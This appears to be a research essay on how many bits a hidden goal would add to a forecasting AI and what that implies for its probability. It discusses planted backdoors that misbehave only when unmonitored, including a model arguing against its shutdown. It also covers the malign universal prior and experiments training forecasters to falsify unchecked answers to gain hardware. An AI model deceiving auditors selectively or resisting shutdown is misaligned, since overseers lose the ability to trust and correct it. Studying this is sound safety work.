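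Researchers can train narrow deviations on purpose. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to behave badly only when the instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers. One version left out obvious risks, and another argued against its own shutdown. Each had a control that always behaved well. They tried ten kinds of attack, collecting 100 answers from each model per attack, and the bad behaviour appeared no more often in these models than in the controls. But the trigger was an explicit statement, which is much easier to recognise than a forecasting question that nobody will check.

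### What human text supplies

All these models learned from text written by people, much of it about characters who want things. To predict a novel, a model has to represent ambition, spite and deceit, and how someone with those traits would speak. Rao and colleagues describe a study in which internal features for misaligned "personas" controlled emergent misalignment, and the feature for a toxic persona predicted it best. The small adapter or vector may therefore do little more than select a character the model already learned in pretraining.

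This makes the measured sizes a poor guide to a system like the Scientist AI, which wouldn't start from a pretrained language model. A language model has learned to write in its characters' voices, so it already has a mechanism by which a character's aims shape its output. Adding such a mechanism to a predictor trained towards the posterior might take few bits or tens of thousands, and no experiment has tested this.

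The experiments also don't measure how likely training is to find such a change without being directed towards it. In every case, researchers chose the new behaviour and provided examples or rewards for it. Finding a 208-bit adapter through thousands of rewarded attempts shows that the change is short, but not whether training on honest forecasts would ever move towards it.

### An experiment for the whole patch

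The method Kane and colleagues used to expose hidden behaviours in their models suggests a way to measure the full patch. They trained each model and its control on blatant examples of the bad behaviour, without the trigger, while allowing only a small share of an adapter's parameters to change. The model with the hidden behaviour learned to show it everywhere faster than its control. Neither model learned the behaviour when too few parameters could change, and both learned it easily when nearly all could. Between these extremes, the researchers could see the difference in size between the changes the two models needed.

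They found the same pattern for behaviours that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B learned to claim falsely that it had run some code, and with 5% of the parameters it got to 64% of the level it reached with all of them. An earlier search had found prompts that trigger this behaviour, but none that trigger angry outbursts or recommending hard drugs, and for those two the figure was zero. These comparisons don't give small absolute limits, though, because 5% of an adapter with 20 million parameters can hold about two million bits.

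To price a hidden goal, researchers would need a forecaster in a simulated world, where they know the honest probability of every event. An operator in the simulation would buy hardware partly on the basis of the forecasts, and auditors would check some of the answers. A separate program could then work out which false answers bring the most hardware, so the target behaviour would have a known aim. The researchers would train four versions of the forecaster:

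| Version | What it does | What the change must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Shifts every answer that can bring hardware | Goal and action |
| Selective | Does so only when nobody will check | Goal, action and recogniser |
| Consistent | Also adjusts the answers to linked questions | All four items |
| Arbitrary | Shifts answers on a random list of questions | The list |

For each version, researchers would look for the smallest change that works, using prompts, compressed examples and adapters of decreasing size and precision, and count every bit, including the code. They would also train a control with the same number of parameters on honest answers, to see how much of the change concerns only the format. Another version could pursue an unrelated goal, such as increasing the number of libraries in one country, to test whether a goal about the system's own computing power takes unusually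 few bits to specify.

Comparison with the arbitrary version helps show whether the selective version uses a rule or a memorised list. By Guo and Li's limit, recognising random questions with one false alarm per thousand takes about ten bits per question, so 100 questions take about 1,000 bits and 1,000 questions take about 10,000. If the selective version uses a rule, its size should stay about the same as the number of target questions grows, and it should give the false answer on suitable questions that were not in its training data.

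Reinforcement learning gives the smallest adapters, but it may not work here. In an experiment by Tan and colleagues, some training records contained a secret two-digit number. Training on the written answers stored 92% of the information in these secrets, while reinforcement learning stored none, because the model rarely or never produced them in its own attempts, so there was little or nothing to reward. An honest forecaster would also rarely produce the specific false answers that earn a reward, so researchers would probably have to train on written answers first and then try to compress the result.

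The rarity of the target questions is another problem. Donoway and colleagues show that a rule that applies to a small share of questions adds to the excess description length only in proportion to that share. With 100 targets among a billion questions, saving one bit on each target lowers the average loss by only 10^-7 bits. A random training set of 10,000 questions would almost certainly contain no targets. Researchers would have to include far more targets in training than occur in practice and measure the excess separately on target and ordinary questions.

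They would then have to check for false alarms at realistic rates. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, they would need to test about three million ordinary questions without a false alarm. For the consistent version, they could use Paleka and colleagues' ten tests on linked questions that were not in the training data, and check whether the false answers contradict each other more often than the honest model's answers do.

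The size of the selective version minus that of the open version is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the length of the recogniser, because both sizes are themselves only upper limits. If the search did badly on the open version, for example, the recogniser would look too short. Repeating the whole search many times with the same method would reduce this problem but not remove it.

The most informative experiment would compare two starting models, a language model and a predictor trained towards the posterior in the same simulated world. If the consistent version took about 500 bits in both, the low estimate would hold even without characters borrowed from human text. If it took 1,000 bits in the language model and the search found nothing below 100,000 in the predictor, that would probably be because the predictor lacks a planner or a route from planning to its answers. Failing to find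 a short change would still be weaker evidence than finding one that works, because gradient descent can miss short programs that exist.

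## From bits to probability

The four items add up to 500 bits when the patch builds each of them from concepts and routines the predictor already has. A patch that stores the questions and answers instead is much longer. Listing the 100 target questions takes 2,465 bits, and a table of 1,000 false answers, covering each target question and nine questions linked to it, takes 6,640. The goal and the planner bring the total to 9,385 bits. This patch could drop them, since it has nothing left to compute, but that would save only 280 bits.

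People who accept the same total can draw opposite conclusions from it. Some think 500 bits make a hidden goal astronomically unlikely, while others think 500 bits are negligible in a network with a trillion parameters.

### Two ways to read a bit

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier description of the Scientist AI, uses a prior that halves the probability of a theory with each extra bit of length. Ten bits of "agentic instructions" therefore divide the probability by 2^10, or 1,024. At that rate, 500 bits divide it by about 10^150.

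Carlsmith instead treats bits as a share of the network. By his reckoning, the 50 bits that name a goal are one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model, and by the same measure the whole patch would be one two-billionth.

The difference is between subtracting lengths and dividing them. If the plain predictor has length L and the deviating one has length L + 500, the halving rule gives

2^−(L + 500) / 2^−L = 2^−500

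The length of the world model, L, cancels, so the result is the same whether L is a thousand bits or a trillion. The result would depend heavily on L if we treated the patch as a share of the network.

Which reading is right depends on why length matters. The halving rule applies when a process weighs whole programs by a prior of this kind or samples from it. The share applies when length matters only because the extra machinery uses capacity that could have gone toward lowering the loss. Carlsmith finds this the most compelling reason to expect simplicity.

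Taking up that room barely raises the model's loss. Suppose doubling the number of parameters removes 7% of a model's avoidable loss. Then giving up 500 parameters out of a trillion raises that loss by a fraction of about 5 × 10^−11. If the avoidable loss is 0.1 bits per question, the patch raises it by about 5 × 10^−12 bits. The hundred five-point shifts from the running example raise the average loss by about 160 times as much, which is still probably too little to influence training.

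Because each extra bit halves the probability, a small error in the estimated description length becomes a large error in the probability. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that different universal machines give different priors. If another reasonable machine shortens the patch that adds the goal by 300 bits, the probability rises by a factor of about 10^90.

Uncertainty about the shortest patch matters even more. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the shortest patch takes 500 bits, but allows a 1% chance that a clever shortcut reduces it to 20. Under the halving rule, the overall probability of a hidden goal is about 0.01 × 2^−20, or one in a hundred million, and practically all of it comes from the shortcut. The probability for 500 bits alone, about 10^−150, is therefore far too low, even if 500 bits is the best estimate and the halving rule is correct.

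### Whether small penalties add up

Many training procedures use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step unless the gradient of the loss offsets the shrinkage. Researchers have disagreed about whether this would slowly remove a hidden goal.

One side imagines a system that, in each of a million training episodes, reasons from its hidden goal to the conclusion that it should behave well. If "make staples" takes less machinery than "make paperclips", the goal should drift from paperclips to staples, since both lead to the same behaviour. A system that dropped the hidden goal and wanted the good behaviour for its own sake would be simpler still. The other side replies that goals which reuse existing concepts add so little length that there may be almost no pressure to drift, and that a pointer to what the developers reward may be no shorter than a pointer to staples. The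 first side answers that even a small penalty on length adds up over many steps, and that repeating the same reasoning in every episode also uses computation.

A Bayesian calculation applies the 500-bit length penalty once, in the prior, so the penalty is still 500 bits after a billion questions. Evidence accumulates with each question, but it is the same for two predictors that have given the same answers.

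Weight decay accumulates only on weights that the loss doesn't maintain. If each step shrinks such a weight by one part in 100,000, a million steps reduce it to about 0.005% of its original size. In a system like evhub's Pascal, the hidden goal produces the good behaviour, so weakening it raises the loss and training restores it. A patched predictor's honest answers don't depend on the patch, so the log loss doesn't restore the patch as it fades, and any false answer scored in training produces a gradient against it.

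This seems to me a fairly strong reason to expect a patch to fade if it appeared early in a long training run. But the concepts and routines that the patch reuses would survive, because the predictor needs them, and only the connections between them would fade. Weight decay also penalises large weights rather than long descriptions, so a patch made of a few small changes could last longer than its length suggests.

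### A goal inside a theory of the world

A goal could be in either of two places in the Scientist AI. The system aims to compute a Bayesian posterior over theories of the world, and one of those theories might contain a goal. It approximates that posterior with a neural network, and the goal might be in the network instead.

The 2025 argument about ten extra bits, from Bengio and colleagues, concerns a theory that explains the data and also encodes hidden instructions. Their theories consist of causal variables, each with only a few direct causes, so they expect an agent to need additional bits. This argument is very strong if an honest theory is available and the dishonest one is the same theory plus a 500-bit patch. The dishonest theory then has prior odds of about 10^−150 relative to the honest one, and fitting the same data equally well doesn't improve those odds.

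They cite Paul Christiano, who argued in 2016 that a prior over programs might favour agents even though nobody adds them. He was writing about the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, which gives each program a weight of 2^−length and predicts by adding up the weights of all programs that fit the data. The argument goes as follows:

1. An AI uses this prior to predict the data from a camera. The honest program has to specify the laws of physics and then pick out that camera from everything in the universe, which takes many bits.
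2. A very short program can run some other universe with simple laws. If life evolves there, the program contains intelligent agents without having to describe them.
3. Those agents realise that someone elsewhere may be using the universal prior to make important decisions. They work out what data such a person would see, and arrange for their own universe to output it.
4. After many correct predictions, they output a false one at a moment when it will influence a decision they care about.

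Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* uses Conway's Game of Life to show how short the laws could be. In that game, a cell's next state depends on whether it is alive now and how many of its eight neighbours are alive. That makes 2 × 9 = 18 cases, so 18 bits are enough to specify any rule of this type, including Conway's, which produces very rich patterns.

If the argument works, the 500-bit total is irrelevant to such a theory, because its goal, planner and recogniser all develop inside the simulated universe. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* quotes a comparison by Wei Dai that makes this explicit. Let P be the laws of physics, I the starting conditions of our universe, and J those of a universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. The two lengths are roughly

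honest: K(P) + K(I | P) + K(our location | P, I)

simulated: K(P) + K(J | P) + K(location of the simulation | P, J)

Neither line has a term for the simulators' technology or plans. The number of simulations hardly matters. Identifying which of a trillion copies the data come from takes about 40 bits, but there are a trillion such programs, so their combined weight is about the same as if there were only one copy.

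The post's author had rejected the argument and now partly accepts it. The universal prior does not include the assumption that the predictor is a machine inside the world, so it needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a sensor somebody built. Simulators who care only about decision makers do not need extra bits for that restriction. For example, suppose a universe has 10^24 planets, of which a thousand have civilisations. Picking one planet from all of them takes about 80 bits, while picking one from the thousand takes about ten. The 70-bit difference could offset whatever makes the simulators' own universe harder to describe.

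Even so, the post lists many conditions. The simulators' universe must be simple and evolve life fairly early, and its inhabitants must have enormous computing power and care about influencing other universes. The theory also has to specify when they intervene. Fewer than 2^k moments have descriptions shorter than k bits, so easily described moments become rarer as time goes on, and each such moment that passes without an intervention is evidence against the theory. The author guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

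A different objection is that the simulators don't know how anyone reads data from their universe. For every program that outputs 1 when they take some action, there is an equally long program that outputs 0, so the simulators would have no reason to think any particular action produces the prediction they want.

*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* argues that no program can calculate the universal prior, so the simulators can't simulate anyone who uses it. They could only simulate people who use a practical substitute, which would favour fast programs. One such prior penalises a program by one bit for every doubling of its running time. The penalty is then 332 bits for a program that needs 10^100 steps to simulate a universe, and 66 bits for one that predicts the camera in 10^20 steps. A commenter on the post replies that the simulators needn't calculate everything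 exactly. Similarly, an expert who is one of ten advising a government can guess which signals will earn its trust without building a copy of the government.

The objection about speed seems to rule out slow simulated universes in any system that has to answer in reasonable time. It also rules out the exact honest theory, since nobody could run our universe's physics in full. Bengio and colleagues expected this in 2025 and gave the example of chemistry, where approximations become preferable to quantum physics when the exact calculation takes too long. They also expect limited computation to count heavily against theories that need inference the data don't call for.

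A version of the argument that doesn't depend on program length appears in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*. An intelligent predictor reasons that others may be running many short, low-compute simulations of predictors like itself, and that it is probably in one of them. If it accepts this, its forecasts will reflect what the simulators would do next. A penalty for slow programs doesn't obviously help here, since the predictor reaches the conclusion by reasoning, without having to run the simulators' universe.

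In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues reply that if a malicious agent dominated the explanation of the data, users could find it by asking for explanations. The posterior would also give a high probability to the harms the agent intends, so the guardrail would withhold more answers.

This is convincing for an agent whose harms happen inside the world the theory describes, but less so for simulators, who could arrange for a dangerous answer to have harmless consequences in their simulation. The theory would then give the harm a low probability. The theorem on dangerous predictors wouldn't reveal the problem, because the harm a predictor would cause is itself calculated from the posterior. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is relative to the posterior and not to the truth.

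### A goal in the network

For the forecasting system, a goal in the network is the more realistic possibility. The reply under *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* connects the two cases. It describes the malign prior as an idealised form of a practical problem, in which a learning algorithm that uses its computation inefficiently may end up containing a more efficient predictor that may have its own goals.

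The remaining worry in Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper is that a malicious process could be hidden in the network's weights behind plausible explanations. They classify this as a deviation of the network from the posterior, not a property of the posterior.

Under that classification, the ten-bit argument doesn't apply to the problem, because the prior over theories determines which answers are correct but doesn't penalise the machinery that the network uses to produce them. The training objective depends on the network's answers, so two networks that give the same answers have the same loss, even if one of them contains a 500-bit patch that hasn't yet done anything. The paper notes that the distribution of networks at initialisation differs from the Bayesian prior. Yet it also says that the rarity of harmful mechanisms among theories motivates its assumption that dangerous networks are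 rare, and this step needs its own argument.

The network can also depart from the posterior for reasons unrelated to length. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues compared training to finding all the world's mountains using only an altimeter, where height represents a theory's probability. A network may give no weight to an excellent short theory because training never came across it.

Length may still matter for networks, but for other reasons, as the table shows.

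| Where length matters | Why | Effect of 500 extra bits |
|---|---|---|
| A theory in the posterior | The prior halves its weight with each bit | Odds fall by 10^150 |
| A network at initialisation | Networks with short descriptions seem to be more common | Odds fall by up to 10^150, if each bit halves the share |
| A network during training | The patch uses parameters that could lower the loss | Loss rises by about 5 × 10^−12 bits per question |

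The figure in the second row relies on experiments with small networks and simple functions, and their results may not carry over to a program like the patch. A developer who wants to rely on the halving rule should therefore test it in networks rather than derive it from the Scientist AI's prior.

### Testing the double penalty

Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that an agentic theory incurs a "double penalty" because it is longer and predicts the data less well. They expected worse predictions because the network never has enough computation, so using some on a long-term plan to take control leaves less for everything else.

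We can calculate the penalty for worse predictions directly. Suppose a system reports a 5% risk where the right answer is 20%. Its expected extra loss is

0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.05) + 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.95) = 0.400 − 0.198 = 0.202 bits

If the training data contain 1,000 such questions, the false answers add about 202 bits to the description of the data under the dishonest theory. In a Bayesian comparison, this multiplies the odds against that theory by about 5 × 10^60, on top of the penalty for its length. If the training data contain none of these questions, the false answers add no bits.

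The running example is close to the second case. Its recogniser picks questions that nobody will check, so their outcomes may never enter the data. Even if all 100 outcomes did, shifting the answers by five points would worsen the fit to the data by only 0.78 bits, which changes the odds by a factor of 1.7. The extra computation hardly matters either. Trying 99 candidate answers on 100 questions takes 9,900 estimates, compared with a billion for the honest answers, although the recogniser also has to run on every question.

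Timing makes it worse. Under *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, a commenter defends a simplified universal prior that considers only programs below a fixed length and running time. Such a predictor has a well-known guarantee. Suppose the mixture of programs includes an honest one with a weight of 2^−K. The mixture must then give the data at least 2^−K times the probability that the honest program gives, and taking logarithms yields

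total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of the honest program + K

Another commenter replies that this doesn't rule out a program with goals, which can wait any length of time before making a false prediction. The reply is correct, because the guarantee limits the total extra loss but not when it occurs. The limit is also loose. If the honest program takes a trillion bits, the guarantee allows about five trillion answers of 5% where the right answer is 20%.

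But waiting keeps a dishonest theory from losing weight without helping it gain any. A theory that starts 500 bits behind an honest one and gives the same answers stays 500 bits behind, so its influence on the forecast remains negligible. Waiting is a serious threat only if the dishonest theory starts with a weight comparable to the honest one's, as Christiano's simulators might.

The prior doesn't help in the network, so training has to rely more on the penalty for worse predictions. The 2026 design improves on ordinary training because it penalises departures from the posterior on a broad range of questions, including questions about harm whose outcomes nobody has recorded. Suppose training includes a billion questions, 1% of them about safety, and the network answers one in 10,000 of those safety questions falsely. That makes 1,000 false answers, so the penalty is again about 202 bits.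 This works only if the training process has a way to determine the posterior's answers. For questions without recorded outcomes, those answers have to be inferred largely from consistency with other answers, and a false story can show the same consistency.

### When the name of the goal is free

All these calculations concern one goal, "more computing power for this system". A developer would be just as worried about a predictor whose goal was influence for its operator, or almost any other goal that false forecasts could achieve. The relevant probability is therefore the probability that the predictor has some hidden goal.

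Suppose there are N possible goals. Each takes log₂ N bits to name and S bits of machinery that works for any of them. Under the halving rule, their combined weight is

N × 2^−(S + log₂ N) = N × 2^−S / N = 2^−S

The effect of the names cancels out when the probabilities of all N goals are added, because each goal's name makes it N times less likely. This holds even if the names differ in length. In any code that lets the reader tell where each name ends, the weights of all the names add up to at most one, and to exactly one if the code wastes nothing.

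In the running example, the names "computing power" and "this system" take 100 of the 500 bits. The recogniser can refer back to these names, so its length stays about the same whichever names are used. The total weight of all predictors with this machinery and some goal is therefore about 2^−400. Many of these goals would be harmless, or impossible to advance through a forecast. If only one pair of names in a million makes a worrying goal, the total weight of the predictors with worrying goals is about 2^−420.

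The other names in the patch don't cancel in the same way. The recogniser needs the concept "checked", and an arbitrary substitute wouldn't work. Several premises might support the same false story, but even a thousand would save only about ten bits.

This calculation also shows that the argument from counting and the argument from simplicity are equivalent under a prior that halves with each additional bit. The first is that there are many more hidden goals than intended ones, and the second is that "pursue some goal" is a shorter specification than "pursue this goal". A shorter specification leaves more bits free, and each way of filling them gives another system that meets the specification.

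Carlsmith warns against confusing the simplicity of a class with the simplicity of its members. If a thousand people in a town are equally likely to be a murderer, "the murderer is a man" needs less evidence than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" because the first description fits more suspects, not because men are simpler. Likewise, the class of predictors with some hidden goal has a weight of 2^−400, but each predictor in it still takes 500 bits to specify.

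Belrose and Pope objected that counting arguments for hidden goals resemble an argument that wrongly predicts that networks will only memorise their training data. The weighted sum avoids that mistake. Suppose a network memorises the labels of 60,000 handwritten digits and gives arbitrary answers on all other images. The arbitrary answers cancel, just as the names of goals do, but the table of labels still takes about 199,000 bits. If a general rule for recognising digits takes 50,000 bits, it gets far more weight than the table. More data lengthens the table but not the rule, so the sum correctly predicts that networks will generalise.

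The sum is therefore a reasonable way to count, but it doesn't by itself favour hidden goals. The odds now depend on the description length of the machinery the goals share instead of the number of goals, and that length depends on the baseline. Suppose the comparison is among evhub's systems, which all have a planner already, and that pointing at the intended goal takes 20 bits, as in Carlsmith's imaginary database. If a hidden goal can be anything and needs no additional machinery, hidden goals are favoured by 2^20, or about a million to one. If it needs one more 20-bit call, perhaps to decide when to defect, the advantage is gone. When the baseline is a plain predictor, the same method gives odds of 2^400 to one against hidden goals.

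Belrose and Pope's doubts about a goal slot matter more here than their point about memorisation. The bits used to name a goal cancel against the number of possible goals only if the same machinery can serve every goal. Suppose instead that each goal consists of its own set of habits, which takes 10,000 bits to describe. Even with 2^100 possible goals, their combined weight is at most 2^−9,900.

One answer to them is that the description length of the machinery for planning and deceiving is irrelevant once a system is known to be capable. Randomly initialised networks can't plan or deceive, and in that sense counting is evidence against deception. But if training has already produced a system that can do both, the prior improbability of those abilities no longer matters. Proponents of this answer accept that the extra computation deception takes is also evidence against it, though they think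 this evidence might be very weak.

The answer is sound for agents trained to get results. For a forecaster, it justifies subtracting only the bits for abilities that prediction already requires, and the 400-bit figure is already for a predictor that can estimate the effects of its answers. If the network also contained a complete planner that accepts any goal, the figure would fall to 340 bits. If it also chose between self-fulfilling forecasts on its own, which the Scientist AI design forbids, the figure would fall to 280. The remaining bits specify connections that accurate forecasting doesn't require, so a forecaster's high capability is little evidence that it has them.
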